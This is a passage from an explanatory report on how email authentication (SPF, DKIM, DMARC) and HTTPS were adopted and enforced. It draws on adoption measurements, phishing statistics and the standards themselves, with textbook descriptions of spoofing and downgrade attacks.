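A spammer who owns a domain can publish an SPF record for free, so even a small benefit makes it worthwhile. Scott Chasin, MX Logic's chief technology officer, suggested in 2005 that spammers wanted to look legitimate and to avoid a notice that Microsoft was planning for Hotmail. The notice would appear on messages from domains that had no record for Sender ID, a variant of SPF. Such a notice gives both honest senders and spammers a reason to adopt the protocol.

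Mori and colleagues inferred three tactics from the contents of spammers' records. Some records permitted the entire internet to send mail, so any hijacked computer would pass. Others listed individual addresses, apparently those of servers that the spammers ran themselves. A third kind included addresses of well-known webmail providers such as Google, presumably to make the domain look respectable. The network also received spam from 950 domains whose records permitted no server at all, which guarantees a fail. Mori and colleagues attributed these records to careless automation.

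A label's contents can thus reveal an imitator, since hardly any honest company would let the whole internet send its mail. Labels that permit many senders, but not everyone, are harder to interpret. Czybik and colleagues found that about a third of domains permit more than 100,000 addresses to send their mail. Anyone who can send from one of those addresses can impersonate the domain's owner, so a pass from such a domain is weak evidence even of identity.

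### Reputation and the price of a new name

SPF's defenders replied that it was never meant to detect spam. In the LWN discussion, a reader called Ross welcomed the news that spammers were publishing SPF records, because doing so forced them to be honest about where their spam came from.

Without authentication, a receiver that blocks a domain for sending spam may be punishing the victim of a forgery, and the spammer can forge another domain. An SPF pass shows that the domain's owner permitted the server to send the message, so blocking the domain penalizes the right party. Mori and colleagues therefore recommend combining SPF with blocklists, since a receiver can confidently reject a message that passes SPF if its domain is on a blocklist. Levine uses the same reasoning to argue for DKIM signatures. It implies that spammers who adopt authentication make themselves easier to block.

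But this works only if losing a domain matters to the sender. Another reader in the same discussion objected that spammers can easily change domains, and domain prices support the objection. ICANN coordinates the internet's domain names, and its *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) puts the average price of a domain registered for phishing at $4.71, compared with $8.62 for a benign one. An attacker who sends 100,000 messages from a phishing domain at that price before it is blocklisted pays less than five cents per thousand messages for the name. Blocking it twice as fast raises that to about nine cents. A blocklisted honest company loses more, because its customers have known its name for years.

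The study behind these prices, *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), tested what draws attackers to a particular seller. It identified about 28,000 domains that criminals had registered for phishing and compared combinations of registrar (the company that sells the name) and ending, such as .com or .top. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious domains. Registrars that let customers register names or open accounts through software had about five times as many malicious domains as others, while strict conditions on who could register were associated with 63% fewer. How quickly registrars took phishing domains down made little difference, probably because even a short-lived site can collect valuable passwords.

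Blocklists cost attackers money because they must keep buying new single-use names to replace those that are caught. But the 49% reflects where attackers buy names, not how much phishing would fall if every registrar charged a dollar more. Nosyk and colleagues recall that when the Chinese registry raised its minimum price for .cn names from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements, spammers moved to other domain endings. Most sellers would have to act together to make names expensive for attackers.

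A receiver can also make new domains less useful to spammers by distrusting names it has not seen before. Greylisting is a mild form of this, and Cloudflare (2026), which filters email for many companies, lists a domain's age among its ten most common threat signals. A spammer must then let a new domain age before using it. This distrust also hurts honest newcomers, because a young company's first messages look just like those from a disposable domain. Receivers would face the same problem with an AI agent that signs with a newly registered name.

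### How much phishing passes now

Recent figures mostly concern phishing, which does more harm than ordinary spam. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, compared 218,079 phishing emails with about two billion clean ones, all delivered to companies in January 2020:

| Check | Phishing that passed | Clean mail that passed | Clean rate divided by phishing rate |
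|---|---|---|---|
| DMARC | 10.4% | 30.0% | 2.9 |
| At least one of SPF and DKIM | 23.3% | 39.6% | 1.7 |
| Both SPF and DKIM | 10.1% | 10.0% | 1.0 |

DMARC was the most informative of these, since it requires SPF or DKIM to succeed for the domain in the From line. Clean mail passed it about three times as often as phishing did. Lacking a pass was much weaker evidence, because 70% of clean mail lacked one too. It raised the chance that a message was phishing from about 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 7,200. These figures exclude mail that filters blocked before delivery, so they describe only the phishing that got past the filters.

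Phishing emails have since become much more likely to pass authentication. Darktrace (2026), a security company, detected 32 million phishing emails in 2025, and 70% of them passed DMARC. Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024) reported an earlier count of 17.8 million, of which 62% passed.

Ordinary mail has improved too, however, and still seems to pass more often than phishing does. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), based on Cloudflare's traffic data, finds that 89% of all mail now passes DMARC. If that rate also holds for the mail Darktrace sees, passing lowers the chance that a message is phishing by only about a fifth, while failing to pass nearly triples it. In 2020, by contrast, a pass was good evidence that a message wasn't phishing, and the lack of one meant little.

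The base rate is uncertain, though. In its 2026 threat report, Cloudflare found that 46% of 450 million emails it had screened failed DMARC, but this figure does not separate malicious from legitimate mail. If only 54% of ordinary mail passed, compared with 70% of phishing, a pass would make an email more likely to be phishing. The 89% figure is probably the better guide because it describes mail in general, but a receiver would do well to measure the rate in its own mail.

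Darktrace traced only 1.6 million of the 32 million phishing emails, or 5%, to domains newly created for the purpose. Even if all of those passed DMARC, about 65% of the phishing emails passed it using other domains. Those emails must have come from domains that attackers had held for a while or that belonged to someone else.

Reputation systems have more trouble with attackers who borrow a trusted name than with those who use disposable ones. Attackers send through hijacked accounts and through bulk-mail services such as Amazon SES and SendGrid, which many receivers trust by default. Luo and colleagues found that more than a third of the phishing in their data came from highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. Companies could not block these networks without losing legitimate mail, because the overwhelming majority of what they sent was harmless. Other networks sent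 almost nothing but phishing, but these changed from month to month, too quickly for fixed blocklists to keep up. Luo and colleagues therefore built a detector that continually updates each network's record. Over four and a half months in commercial use, it found 3 to 5% more attacks than the existing filters had caught.

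## DMARC: publishing a record without enforcing it

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties email authentication to the From line, which SPF ignores. It also lets a domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails the check. More than half of the most popular domains now have a DMARC record, but about half of those records give recipients no protection.

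### What a missing signature means

DMARC relies on SPF and on DKIM signatures. A DKIM signature is in the message's header and names the domain that signed. It covers some of the header lines, always including the From line, and a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Because the signature is part of the message, it usually stays valid after simple forwarding, which breaks SPF.

Länge and colleagues point out that a missing signature is ambiguous, because the real sender may not use DKIM. In the DKIM standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, Crocker et al. (2011) therefore advise receivers to treat missing and failed signatures alike, and not to refuse a message solely for either reason. Treating failed signatures more harshly would achieve little, since a forger can leave the signature out.

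The DKIM standard treats a missing signature as a good reason to refuse a message only if the sender has agreed with the receiver to sign everything. A bank could make such an agreement with Gmail, but it could hardly make one with every mail server in the world. DMARC lets the bank make a single public declaration instead.

### How DMARC works

The bank publishes its declaration in the internet's directory of names, under `_dmarc.bank.example`:

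`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example`

The `p` field holds the policy, and `rua` gives an address for reports. When a message arrives, a receiver that takes part in DMARC does the following:

1. It takes the domain from the From line and looks for a DMARC record. If there is none, DMARC does not apply, and the receiver treats the message as it would have done without DMARC.
2. It runs the SPF and DKIM checks and notes which domain each one succeeded for.
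3. It compares those domains with the one in the From line. Under the usual "relaxed" setting they are aligned if they belong to the same organisation, so a signature from `news.bank.example` counts for `bank.example`. The "strict" setting requires identical domains.
4. If at least one successful check is aligned, the message passes. Otherwise it fails, and the receiver looks at the policy.

The owner can choose among three policies. With `none`, the owner expresses no preference about mail that fails. With `quarantine`, the owner considers such mail suspicious, and receivers usually put it in the spam folder. With `reject`, the owner considers the use of its name invalid and wants receivers to refuse the message.

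Suppose an attacker owns `quick-parcel.example` and has set up SPF and DKIM for it. The attacker sends a message with `security@bank.example` in the From line. Both checks succeed, but for `quick-parcel.example`, which has nothing to do with the bank, so the message fails DMARC. Its fate then depends on what the bank has published:

| The bank's policy | What happens to the forged message | What the bank learns |
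|---|---|---|
| No record | The receiver's ordinary spam filter decides | Nothing |
| None | The receiver's ordinary spam filter decides | The message appears in a report |
| Quarantine | It goes to the spam folder | The message appears in a report |
| Reject | The receiving server refuses it | The message appears in a report |

The reports are summaries, which receivers should send at least once a day. They list the servers that sent mail in the bank's name and whether that mail passed. The bank can use them to warn customers about a phishing campaign, or to discover that a company it hired to send newsletters fails the check. Under a policy of none, the reports are the main benefit the owner gets from the record.

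Sometimes a temporary fault prevents the receiver from looking up the record. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), lets the receiver choose whether to fail open and deliver the message, or fail closed and return a temporary error so that the sender can try again. Failing closed does fairly little harm here, because a legitimate mail server will resend the message after a delay.

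### Failing closed for one name

DMARC lets a receiver decide how to treat unauthenticated mail separately for each name, whereas with SPF and DKIM alone it has to choose one treatment for all such mail. If the bank publishes a reject policy and a local florist publishes nothing, the receiver can refuse unauthenticated mail in the bank's name and still accept the florist's. The adoption threshold then applies only to mail in the bank's name, and the bank can bring the authenticated share of its genuine mail close to 100% by fixing its own systems. The policy protects the bank at every receiver that honours it, even if no other sender adopts DMARC.

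The same approach could work for AI agents whose publishers own a name that receivers can look up. It would not work for an agent known only by a display name, because nobody has the authority to say how the real holder of that name identifies itself.

A DMARC policy also depends on receivers to enforce it. The Japanese internet provider Asahi Net began enforcing senders' policies only on 26 November 2026 (Touil, 2026, *Asahi Net Enforces DMARC on Inbound Mail From 26 November*). Until then, a bank with a reject policy could not count on it to protect Asahi Net's customers.

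DMARC also covers only the exact domain name. An attacker can register `bank-security.example`, set up SPF and DKIM, publish a reject policy and pass every check. An attacker can also use an unrelated domain and write "Your Bank" in the display name, the part of the From line that many mail programs show most prominently. Herr and Levine state that DMARC addresses neither trick, and that a pass implies no judgement about the message or the domain's owner.

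### The mailbox providers' rules

For years, few domain owners published DMARC records. Länge and colleagues cite measurements from before 2019 that found them on less than 5% of domains. The largest mailbox providers then required senders to authenticate their email to reach users.

In 2022, Gmail began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to its users. The number of unauthenticated messages that users received then fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), Google's announcement of its next set of rules. Google reported this decrease in October 2023, before its DMARC requirement took effect, though people sometimes credit the decrease to that requirement.

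The new rules apply to bulk senders, which Google defines as senders of close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within a day. Since February 2024 they have had to use both SPF and DKIM, and the domain in the From line must align with at least one of them. They also need a DMARC record, which Google planned to enforce from June 2024 at the earliest. Yahoo introduced similar rules in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. All three accept a policy of none, although Microsoft recommends reject.

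Since November 2025, Gmail has enforced its rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections. The rules have stayed the same since 2024, but the penalty has changed (Satish M, *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026*, 2026).

Google also penalizes a missing DMARC record less severely than missing authentication or alignment. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail may refuse messages that lack authentication or alignment, or put them in the spam folder. The listed penalty for a missing DMARC record is that the sender can no longer get help with delivery problems. Google also has an error code for slowing down mail from a domain without a record, but it lists no code for permanently refusing that mail. A bulk sender that follows the rules with a policy of "none" has already done most of the hard work needed for enforcement, because its mail has to be authenticated and aligned.

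Google also says bulk senders should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and they lose access to delivery support if it exceeds 0.3%. Authentication makes this rule easier to apply because Google can attribute complaints to the right domain. Google enforces its requirements faster for domains that have recently begun sending in bulk. But a spammer can spread mail over many domains and stay well below 5,000 messages a day from each.

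Google also reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages under the 2024 rules, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024. If both numbers describe the same fall, the total went from about 408 billion to 143 billion. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a blog post by Valimail, which sells DMARC services, repeats these figures from a Forbes article. Valimail saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or a DMARC record in the first sixty days of 2024.

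These figures are good evidence that the rules made senders authenticate, but much weaker evidence of any effect on fraud. Unauthenticated mail falls when honest companies fix their servers, when Gmail blocks forgeries, and when attackers switch to domains that pass authentication. The last of these does little to help users, and phishing emails have become more likely to pass DMARC in recent years.

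### How many domains enforce

Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 of the most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. The share with the configuration they recommend, which combines reports with a reject policy for all mail, rose from 13.1% to 14.8%.

They sorted the valid records by how well each would protect a recipient if receivers followed it. In April 2025 the records divided as follows:

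| Protection for recipients | With a report address | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 15.5% | 51.2% |
| Only for some forged messages | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| At least the spam folder | 17.0% | 3.3% | 20.3% |
| Refusal of all forged messages | 23.8% | 2.9% | 26.7% |

The first row includes some domains whose main policy is strict. An owner can set a separate policy for subdomains, and if that policy is `none`, an attacker can invent an address such as `john@support.bank.example`. Another 1% of all records were invalid. Some owners misspelt the policy, for example as "quarantinei", and one common mistake was to leave out "mailto:" before the report address.

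"No protection" here means the domain owner gives receivers no instruction to act. Länge and colleagues deliberately left spam filters out of their analysis. A filter can still count a DMARC failure against a message when the policy is "none", and Google describes such failures as one of several factors in its decisions. But the domain owner cannot rely on this, and filters differ between receivers.

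Later measurements give quite different totals. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, published two of them on its Pulse website in 2026. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* counts records among the top million domains, and Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* covers the top 100,000. *DMARC Adoption 2026* (2026), by DMARCguard, which sells DMARC tools, covers 5.5 million domains. In the table, a domain enforces DMARC if its policy is quarantine or reject.

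| Measurement | Domains | Publish a record | Publishers that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | 100,000 | 55.6% | 47% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 | 58.1% | 64% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 1 million | 46% | 47% |
| DMARCguard, 2026 | 5.5 million | 30% | 42% |

The figures in the third column differ mainly because of domain popularity. Czybik and colleagues also found that the top million domains use DMARC more often than less popular ones, so a larger sample gives a lower rate. Larger samples may also contain more domains that hardly use email. Even in Berezin's top million, only about 659,000 domains on a typical day publish where their mail should go. Owners of the others may see no point in a DMARC record, although attackers can forge mail from those domains too. Among domains that receive mail through Microsoft 365, Chenard found a DMARC record on 89%,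 after adjusting for popularity.

Differences in enforcement are harder to explain. Chenard's figure is 64%, while Länge and colleagues found 47% in a sample of the same size. Länge and colleagues use a stricter definition, which includes the subdomain policy and requires the policy to apply to all mail. But this can explain little of the gap among domains with a reject policy, because 16.1% of their sample had such a policy and 14.7% still qualified for the best category under the strict definition. The other likely causes are the sixteen months between the two scans and the different lists of domains.

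All four studies count a small shop's domain and a global bank's equally. Large companies send far more mail and are more likely to authenticate it, so 89% of all mail can pass DMARC even though almost half of the top 100,000 domains have no record.

### Is "none" a stage or a resting place?

A policy of none can be sensible. Herr and Levine recommend starting with it and collecting reports, because in all but the simplest organisations someone has overlooked a server or an outside company that sends mail. If the owner chose reject at once, receivers would refuse mail from these sources. Finding and fixing them all may take many months. On this reading, owners who stay at none are moving towards a stricter policy.

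Berezin instead thinks that the providers' rules made having a record the minimum, and that a large part of the internet did no more. The most common record in his data, published by 58,064 domains, is `v=DMARC1; p=none;`. Another 32,682 have the same record without the last semicolon. Together these make up a fifth of the records he found. Neither version includes a report address, so the domains' owners cannot be using these records to monitor anything.

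The daily scans by Länge and colleagues can be used to test both readings because they track the same domains over time. In April 2025, 19,625 domains had a record that gave no protection but requested reports, as a monitoring stage requires. By December, 968 of them had reached the recommended configuration and another 1,257 the quarantine level. Most domains that reached the recommended configuration during those months already had a weaker record, and only 19% went straight from having none. Monitoring is therefore a real stage that many owners complete.

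But those 2,225 domains are only 11% of the monitoring group. If 11% of the remaining domains left the group every eight months, half would still be in it after nearly four years. That is much longer than an audit of mail servers should take. For organisations with particular reason to be careful about reject, Herr and Levine suggest at least a month at none and then at least a month at quarantine.

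The 8,508 domains that had neither protection nor reports changed even less. At least 271 of them (3%) went to quarantine or reject. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because Länge and colleagues list only the more common sequences of changes. Another 407 added a report address and so began monitoring. A report address is a useful clue to whether an owner intends to go further, though it may show only that the owner takes email security seriously in general.

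New adopters divide in the same way. Of 4,069 domains that published their first valid record during the study, 31% started with reports but no protection, and another 31% started with neither. Only 17% went directly to refusing all forged mail, with or without reports. An influx of new adopters can therefore lower the share of domains that enforce, even if no existing owner becomes less strict. This may explain why the enforcing share in Berezin's data fell by 0.44 percentage points in a month.

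The evidence favours Berezin's reading for most of these domains. Leaving the policy unenforced is understandable for an owner who mainly wants to reach Gmail users. Publishing the minimum record takes a few minutes and satisfies the rule. Moving to a reject policy takes more work and risks blocking genuine invoices and password resets, while much of the benefit goes to the people who would otherwise receive the forgeries.

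The minimum record also reveals little about the sender, since a spammer can publish it as easily as an honest company can. A reject policy doesn't prove the sender is honest either, but it does protect others from anyone who forges that domain.

A stricter requirement can lead more domains to enforce DMARC. The US government's directive BOD 18-01 required federal agencies to publish a reject policy, and *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) puts adherence in the federal civilian branch at over 99%. A government can order its own agencies to do this and help them when something breaks. If Gmail required a reject policy from every bulk sender, it would have to consider the genuine mail that strict policies block.

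### Mailing lists and the revised standard

When an employee of a company with a reject policy posts to a mailing list, the list's server sends the message to all subscribers with the employee's address still in the From line. SPF no longer provides an aligned pass, because the message now comes from the list's server. If the list has added a footer, the DKIM signature fails as well. A receiver that follows the company's reject policy then refuses the message, and the list's software may treat the receiving subscriber's address as invalid and cancel the subscription.

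Simple forwarding causes less trouble, because the DKIM signature normally remains valid even though SPF fails. Herr and Levine therefore require domain owners who publish a reject policy to sign their mail with DKIM rather than rely on SPF alone.

Large consumer mail systems began publishing reject policies about ten years ago, and mailing list software has since adopted workarounds. Some lists put their own address in the From line. Others turn `bob@example.com` into something like `bob=example.com@user.somelist.example`, which belongs to the list's domain and so passes DMARC. The message gets through, but the pass no longer shows that Bob's domain authorised it, only that the list's domain did.

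Engineers have sought a better solution for a decade. The best-known attempt is the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), in which each server that passes on a message adds a signed record of its authentication results. Google exempts forwarded and mailing list messages from its alignment rule but requires them to carry ARC headers. According to Herr and Levine, neither ARC nor any other such method is widely used.

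The current version of DMARC dates from 20 May 2026. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) explains that this version ended several years of work and put the protocol on the IETF's Standards Track, the path for its formal internet standards. Domain owners can now set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, but they can no longer apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail. That option gave weak protection because an attacker could get more forged messages through by sending more.

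The standard also forbids receivers from refusing a message solely because it fails DMARC and the owner's policy is reject. They need other evidence, such as the message's content or the domain's usual sending pattern, and without it they must treat the policy as quarantine. Organisations whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish reject. A university might therefore settle on a weaker policy deliberately, and an outside observer cannot distinguish that choice from neglect by looking at the policy alone.

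Herr and Levine do not expect this advice to have much effect. They write that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and few organisations consider how their policy affects their users' mail to mailing lists. A receiver that rejects every message that fails DMARC still blocks some genuine ones, even when the sender's domain has set DMARC up correctly.

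## HTTPS: how encryption went from exception to default

The web has replaced its unprotected protocol much more fully than email has. Web pages originally travelled over the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which sends everything as readable text. Anyone on the path between a browser and a website, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, could read a password or alter the page. HTTPS sends the same traffic through an encrypted connection. Fewer than half of the pages people opened in Chrome used it in 2015, but nearly all do now.

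### What a certificate proves

A website that offers HTTPS needs a certificate, which links a cryptographic key to the site's domain. Certificates are issued by certificate authorities, organisations that browser makers trust, after they check that the applicant controls the domain. This check can be fully automatic, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the site. When someone visits `bank.example`, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key.

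Felt, Barnes and colleagues write in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that HTTPS prevents anyone on the network path from reading the traffic or changing it unnoticed, and lets the browser verify that it has reached the domain it requested. An eavesdropper can still see the site's name and roughly how much data passes. HTTPS also doesn't protect against attackers who exploit a flaw in the website itself.

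Like a DKIM signature, a certificate is not evidence that the domain's owner is honest. A fraudster who owns `bank-security.example` can get a valid one, and a victim who enters a password there sends it to the fraudster over an encrypted connection.

### The adoption curve

The adoption curve differs depending on whether one counts the pages people open or the websites that exist. Google has tracked Chrome's page loads since 2015, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the trend. Google (2016) and Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS* give figures for the years of fastest growth. *Top 1 Million Analysis* (Helme, 2026) counts how many of the million most popular sites redirect visitors from HTTP to HTTPS. The table combines these figures with Felt and colleagues' figure of 8% for 2016.

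| Date | Pages opened in Chrome over HTTPS | Top million sites that redirect to HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | Under 7% |
| Autumn 2016 | More than half on desktop computers | 8% |
| Autumn 2017 | 64% on Android, over 75% on Macs | No figure |
| 2020 | 95–99% | At least 53% |
| 2025–26 | 95% on Windows, 84% on Linux | 80% |

The two columns differ so much because people spend most of their time on a few large sites, which adopted HTTPS first. In February 2017, 87% of the hundred most popular sites supported HTTPS, compared with 60% of the top 10,000 and 40% of the top million. The redirect count also leaves out sites that support HTTPS but don't send every visitor to it. HTTP Archive crawls millions of sites and publishes a yearly report. The report's *Security* chapter found HTTPS on 97.3% of mobile home pages in 2025. HTTP Archive's figure for 2022 was 89%.

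Even the share of page loads that use HTTPS depends on how people browse. Suppose two people search over HTTPS and then read the same nine results over HTTP. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of their page loads use HTTPS. The other returns to the search page after each result, so about 50% do. Felt and colleagues therefore used several measures, and all of them rose.

HTTPS use also varied widely between countries. In February 2017, Chrome users on Windows opened 63% of pages over HTTPS in the United States but only 29% in South Korea. Of the hundred most popular sites in South Korea, 75% supported HTTPS, so a lack of support doesn't fully explain the low figure. People there may have spent most of their time on a few of the sites that didn't support it.

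At the time, Felt and colleagues predicted that the less popular sites would need another five years unless a tool or hosting service brought a breakthrough. Judging by HTTP Archive's 89% for 2022, the prediction was about right.

The share of pages loaded over HTTPS has grown slowly since 2020, mainly because of private addresses. A home router's settings page often has the address 192.168.0.1, which millions of other routers share, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it. Excluding private addresses raises the 2025 share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

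### What each push changed

The technology for HTTPS existed by the late 1990s, but most sites had little reason to use it. Certificates cost money and were difficult to install, and the risks of going without encryption fell mostly on visitors rather than site owners. Bucknall and colleagues call these barriers practical and economic rather than technical.

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority set up by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and the University of Michigan, made HTTPS cheaper and easier for website owners to adopt by giving away certificates and supplying software that automates their deployment. By 2016 it was signing about 55,000 certificates a day, according to *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016). *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) studied its first year and found that it was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting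 market, where the price of a certificate matters most.

Other measures gave sites more reason to adopt HTTPS. In August 2014 Google began ranking HTTPS sites higher in its search results, though it called this a very lightweight signal. Browser makers also limited some features to HTTPS pages, including service workers, which let a site work offline, and access to the visitor's location. A site gets these benefits even if no other site has adopted HTTPS, so they avoid the bootstrapping problem.

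Browser warnings gave website owners who might have ignored the risk to their customers a reason to leave HTTP, because customers would see the warnings. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn people entering passwords or card numbers on an HTTP page. Later that year Chrome extended its "Not secure" label to HTTP pages on which people entered any data, and to all HTTP pages in its private browsing mode. From July 2018 it labelled every HTTP page.

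The US government required its agencies to support HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016. This mandate was partial, since it directly affected only those sites.

Most of these pushes overlapped, so the adoption curve alone can't show how much each contributed. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among large sites to public demand and the reserved features, and the growth among small sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace that had begun to support HTTPS. This is their judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because the price of a certificate matters little to a large company.

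HTTPS support among the top million sites rose from 30% in April 2016 to 40% in February 2017. Almost all of this growth came before the password warnings took effect, though Google had announced them in September 2016 and some owners may have prepared. Among a hundred leading sites that Google tracks, the number using HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 in the year to February 2017, and then to 71 by about October. The warnings may have caused this faster growth, but so may the spread of HTTPS itself, since Felt and colleagues expected the remaining sites to feel pressure as it became the industry's norm.

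In 2025, Let's Encrypt supplied the certificates for 52.6% of the sites in HTTP Archive's crawl. That share can overstate Let's Encrypt's effect on HTTPS adoption, because some of those sites' owners would otherwise have bought a certificate or received one from their hosting company.

A change is easier to measure when a browser maker switches it on at a known date. Firefox has tried HTTPS first for every page since version 136, released in 2025, and Mozilla (2025) estimates that this raised the number of HTTPS requests by at least 1.5%. The gain was small because more than 90% of links and redirects already pointed to HTTPS addresses (Mozilla, 2025).

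A hosting company can also switch many sites to HTTPS without their owners doing anything. In Helme's crawl of June 2026, 44% of the sites that responded used the network company Cloudflare, so a change in its defaults immediately changes the figures for the whole web. One company's decision can therefore be counted as adoption by hundreds of thousands of sites.

### How an attacker keeps a visitor on HTTP

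As long as browsers accept both versions, an attacker on the path can try to force the unprotected one. Suppose that a customer in a café types `bank.example`, and the browser starts with HTTP, as all major browsers did by default in 2017:

1. The browser sends an unencrypted request. The bank would normally answer with a redirect to HTTPS.
2. The attacker, who runs the wireless network, intercepts the request and opens an HTTPS connection to the bank in the customer's place.
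3. The attacker passes the bank's pages on to the customer over HTTP and replaces every HTTPS link with an HTTP one.
4. The customer logs in, and the attacker reads the password.

The bank receives an ordinary encrypted connection, and the customer sees the bank's real pages. The only sign of the downgrade is the missing HTTPS in the address bar. The downgrade works even though both the bank and the browser support HTTPS.

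Even when a browser tries HTTPS first, an attacker can block that connection and wait for the browser to fall back to HTTP, as van Diepen, Zapletal and Kuipers (2026) explain in *Securing the Web with HSTS-Enforced*. The browser cannot distinguish a bank's site under this attack from an old site that never adopted HTTPS. Firefox's new default fails open in this way, so it protects against an attacker who only listens to traffic but not against one who interferes with it.

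### HSTS: a site's own order to fail closed

The browser needs to know beforehand that the bank always supports HTTPS. HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a standard from 2012, lets a site declare this by adding a line to its responses:

`Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains; preload`

The first value makes the browser use only HTTPS for this domain for 31,536,000 seconds (one year). The second extends the rule to subdomains such as `login.bank.example`. The site uses the third to request a place on a list that comes with the browser. If the certificate is invalid during that year, the browser will not let the visitor continue. robalexdev points out in *HSTS Preload Adoption and Challenges* that people are poor at judging whether a certificate warning means an attack or a misconfiguration. HSTS removes that decision, but it does not determine what browsers do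 when a check for withdrawn certificates gets no response.

HSTS works much like a strict DMARC policy, but it is enforced more reliably because most people use one of a few browsers, and all the major ones apply the rule.

The first visit is vulnerable because a browser gets the rule only from a response sent over HTTPS, and an attacker who controls the first connection can keep that response from reaching it. The protection also lapses if the visitor stays away longer than the stated period or deletes the browsing history.

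The preload list closes this gap by giving the browser the rule before the first visit. Chrome's developers maintain the list, and other browsers also use it. To qualify, a site must set a period of at least a year, include its subdomains, send the `preload` value and redirect correctly. Van Diepen and colleagues count only about 165,000 domains on the list that still meet these conditions. They also found that most major international banks were not on the list, although banks have more reason than most sites to be on it.

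Adoption of HSTS itself has grown steadily. Felt and colleagues found it on 3% of the top million sites in February 2017, with a stated period of at least six months. In June 2026 Helme found it on 252,846 sites, or 31% of those that responded. But many sites configure it weakly:

| Setting | Share of sites with HSTS |
|---|---|
| Period of at least a year | 69% |
| Subdomains included | 50% |
| Request for preloading | 29% |
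| All three | 21% |

Of the 73,792 sites that ask for preloading, 28% don't qualify because they fail at least one of the other two conditions. HTTP Archive found that another 4% of HSTS sites set the period to zero, which switches the rule off. Some owners may do this deliberately to withdraw from HSTS, since a browser that has stored the rule would otherwise keep applying it.

Some owners may also choose weaker settings out of caution. If an owner applies the rule to all subdomains but has forgotten an old one that works only over HTTP, visitors can no longer reach it, and the owner can cancel the rule in their browsers only over a working HTTPS connection. A shorter expiry period limits the damage but leaves more returning visitors unprotected.

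### How the padlock lost its meaning

For many years browsers showed a padlock beside the address of an HTTPS page, and many people took it as a sign that the site was safe. At first this was a fairly good guess, because few fraudsters obtained certificates. According to quarterly reports from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, the share of phishing sites with HTTPS rose from below 5% at the end of 2016 to 49% in the third quarter of 2018 and 84% at the end of 2020.

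The measures that led honest sites to adopt HTTPS also worked on phishers. Phishers could get free certificates too, and browsers first showed warnings on pages that ask for passwords, as a typical phishing page does. Without HTTPS, a phishing page would have had a warning beside its login form.

Comparing these figures with Chrome's page loads gives a rough idea of what the padlock was worth:

| | End of 2016 | End of 2020 |
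|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites with HTTPS | Under 5% | 84% |
| All page loads with HTTPS | About 50% | 95–99% |
| Effect of HTTPS on the odds of phishing | Divides them by at least 10 | Lowers them by 12–15% |
| Effect of plain HTTP on the odds of phishing | Roughly doubles them | Multiplies them by 3 to 16 |

In 2016, having HTTPS was strong evidence that a site was honest, while lacking it was only weak evidence that a site was dishonest. By 2020, nearly all honest sites used HTTPS, so having it no longer set a site apart and lacking it had become strong evidence of dishonesty.

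The comparison probably overstates how well a padlock indicated an honest site, because most page loads go to large sites that people visit every day, whereas a phishing site is nearly always new to its victim. HTTPS was less common among unfamiliar sites. If, say, only 75% of the honest unfamiliar sites had it in 2020, there would have been adverse selection, with a padlock being slight evidence of phishing.

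The absence of HTTPS also becomes a weaker sign of phishing as more phishers adopt it. If all of them did, a page without HTTPS could not be a phishing site, but its connection would still be open to tampering, which HTTPS protects against.

Browsers once displayed a stronger mark, the company's name next to the address, for sites with an extended-validation certificate. For these certificates, the authority also checks the legal identity of the company behind the site. Chrome and Firefox removed the mark in autumn 2019. The Chrome team said its own research and earlier studies showed that the mark did not protect people as intended, because they were no more careful when it was missing.

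Customers could hardly have spotted an impostor by its missing extended-validation mark, since almost every honest site lacked the mark too. They would have had to remember that their bank normally showed its name. Even at their peak in 2020, extended-validation certificates appeared on only 15,604 of the top million sites, Helme found. By June 2026 the number had fallen to 4,186. This suggests that many companies had paid mainly for the name display, though some may have switched to free certificates anyway.

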